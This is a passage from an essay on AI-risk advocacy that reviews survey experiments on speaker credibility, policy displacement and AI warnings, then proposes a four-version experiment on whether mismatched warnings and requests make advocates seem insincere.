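Whittaker and Sacks both said that if AI company heads feared their technology, they could slow down without waiting for a law. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber studied a similar complaint about climate scientists. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes their surveys of about 3,000 Americans, who read about a climate researcher advising an audience to save energy. The surveys varied what participants learned about the researcher's own habits, such as flying to lectures or wasting energy at home.

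On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, speakers who used little energy at home scored 0.55 on average, and speakers who used a lot scored 0.00. *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) repeated the test with 3,646 people and found averages of 0.51 and 0.07.

The credibility score combines six ratings, including whether the speaker's advocacy is sincere and whether the speaker's behaviour matches the advice. The wasteful home was bound to lower the behaviour rating, but even a fall from the top of that rating's range to the bottom would have lowered the score by only 0.33, and the score fell by 0.44. The wasteful home must therefore have lowered at least one other rating too, though the combined score doesn't show whether sincerity was one of them.

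Support for the speaker's policy fell much less than faith in the speaker did. It dropped by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies tested. For the sixth, renewable energy, which was the most popular, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The surveys bear more on Whittaker's objection than on the usual charge of insincerity, because they varied the speaker's behavior rather than the size of the request. In another experiment, with 1,772 people, speakers who had cut their energy use regained their credibility, which suggests that Anthropic's training delay may improve the company's standing with the public. Participants also objected less to a speaker's flying than to energy waste at home. Attari and colleagues think many people may excuse flying as part of a researcher's job. AI company heads who blame competition for their pace are asking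 to be excused on much the same grounds.

### Do mild measures displace strong ones?

In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) report six experiments in which people supported a carbon tax less when there was also a mild alternative, enrolling households in green energy plans by default. The researchers thought the mild measure gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. They removed the effect by making the tax seem less costly and explaining how little the mild measure would achieve.

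This supports Collman's advice that advocates publish their ideal policy alongside the one they are campaigning for. An advocate who calls a disclosure law only a small step gives people less reason to think the law solves the problem.

Polls on AI are consistent with some displacement, but they are weak evidence of it. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban or no rules at all. The Future of Life Institute found majority support for a pause. AIPI's voters may have been less drawn to a ban because they were offered a moderate option. But a ban is also a larger request than a pause until AI is safe, so the two surveys might have differed anyway.

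### Experiments on AI warnings

Research on AI has focused on warnings rather than remedies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

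The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, but this may have been due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. A few headlines about extinction therefore seem to shift people's beliefs slightly.

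Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, a complaint made by Calo and other critics. Their participants rated the immediate risks as more likely than the existential ones even after reading about catastrophe. But a survey of the public can't show whether such talk leads governments and funders to divert money from present harms.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested which messages might move people to act. Among 1,063 respondents, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential, and warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives.

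The two studies are compatible, since a headline can make extinction seem more possible without making anyone want to act. Campaigners might reasonably conclude that they should talk more about jobs. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* doesn't show that they should ask for less, because it compared kinds of harm, not sizes of remedy. A campaigner can warn about jobs and still ask for a prohibition, as the Future of Life Institute partly did in its 2025 statement.

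Other studies survey people before or after they hear an argument. In a pilot study described on the Effective Altruism Forum, Noah Wilson had people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But people who have just read a persuasive article may overstate how much it changed their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) avoids this problem by surveying the audience of a Harvard book talk both before and after the event, though people who attend such a talk may be unusually open to the speaker's argument.

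Two studies of public opinion on AI measure perceived risk and support for regulation, but neither shows whether the size of a proposed policy changes belief in the risk. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examines how perceived risk and trust relate to support for soft and strong regulation. If people who fear AI are more likely to support a ban, the fear may have led to the support. Solution aversion could produce the same correlation, if people who don't mind a ban find it easier to admit that AI is dangerous. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents how risky they thought AI was before the survey's experiment began. That order makes sense in a study of which regulations people prefer, but it means that nothing they read later could have changed their answers about the risk.

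None of these studies varies both the warning and the policy attached to it, so none of them tests either objection directly.

### Why the older results may not apply to AI

Party politics probably strengthened the reaction that Campbell and Kay measured, because American conservatives generally opposed the best-known climate policies. A ban on superintelligence divides people less neatly by party, and Rice and Bannon both signed a call for one. It would also take away little that voters already have, whereas a carbon tax raises the price of things they buy every week. Aversion to an AI ban may therefore be weaker, or strongest among people whose income depends on AI.

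The mobile-phone texts said that existing limits were adequate, so news of a precaution gave readers a reason to suspect they weren't. Someone who has just heard that AI could kill everyone won't learn much more about the danger from the size of the policy requested, but may learn more about the speaker.

The charge of insincerity also depends on a mismatch in size between the problem and the remedy, which was missing from the mobile-phone experiments. Tighter limits on masts seem a natural response to a possible health risk, but a yearly safety report looks tiny next to human extinction. The climate scientists' behaviour did clash with their advice, but they could have insulated their homes without a rival burning the fuel they saved, whereas an AI company that stops alone may fall behind.

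The participants were mostly students, university staff and online volunteers. In its account of the climate surveys, Indiana University raises the open question of whether a scientist's behaviour matters to lawmakers. Lawmakers often see modest bills from alarmed people, so they may find a small request less suspicious than other people do.

### An experiment that would test both objections

A researcher could write four versions of the same short speech:

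| | Asks for disclosure | Asks for prohibition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Extinction warning** | AI could kill everyone, so companies should publish their safety tests | AI could kill everyone, so governments should ban superintelligence |
| **Moderate warning** | AI could cause serious accidents, so companies should publish their safety tests | AI could cause serious accidents, so governments should ban superintelligence |

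Each participant would read one randomly chosen version. They would then say how likely they think AI is to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, whether they think the speaker believes the warning, and how much they support each of the two policies. Asking everyone about both policies would show whether reading about disclosure lowers support for a prohibition.

If proposing an extreme remedy makes a warning less believable, people who read about a prohibition should believe in the danger less than people who read about disclosure. They should believe in it more if they take a strong remedy as a sign of danger.

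The charge of insincerity makes a more specific prediction, that a request for disclosure will make the speaker seem insincere mainly when the warning is about extinction. Suppose the average ratings of sincerity, out of 100, were as follows:

| Warning | Disclosure | Prohibition | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Moderate | 64 | 60 | −4 |

The 12-point difference could just mean that people who call for bans sound more sincere. The moderate warning is a check on this, and with that warning the speaker who wants a ban seems 4 points less sincere. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the effect of the mismatch between warning and request, 12 − (−4) = 16 points.

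Real effects would probably be smaller. The researcher would need about 1,600 people for each version, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a mismatch effect of 0.14 standard deviations, the size of the effect Simpson and colleagues found for radical tactics. That is expensive but possible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people across their three experiments.

Three additions would make the results more useful:

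- **No request.** Some participants would read a warning with no policy attached, like the extinction statement of 2023. This would show whether either request changes belief compared with the warning alone.
- **Different speakers.** The speaker would be a university scientist in some versions and the head of an AI company in others, because listeners may suspect a company of regulatory capture when it asks for strict rules.
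- **A real petition.** Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI chatbots to persuade people, and measured both attitudes and behaviour, such as signing real petitions. They found no evidence of a correlation between the effects on the two. A speech that raises support for a ban in a questionnaire might therefore not persuade anyone to do anything about it.

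The researcher should also ask participants beforehand how they feel about government regulation in general. If only those who dislike it doubt the danger after reading about a ban, advocates would know which audiences to worry about.
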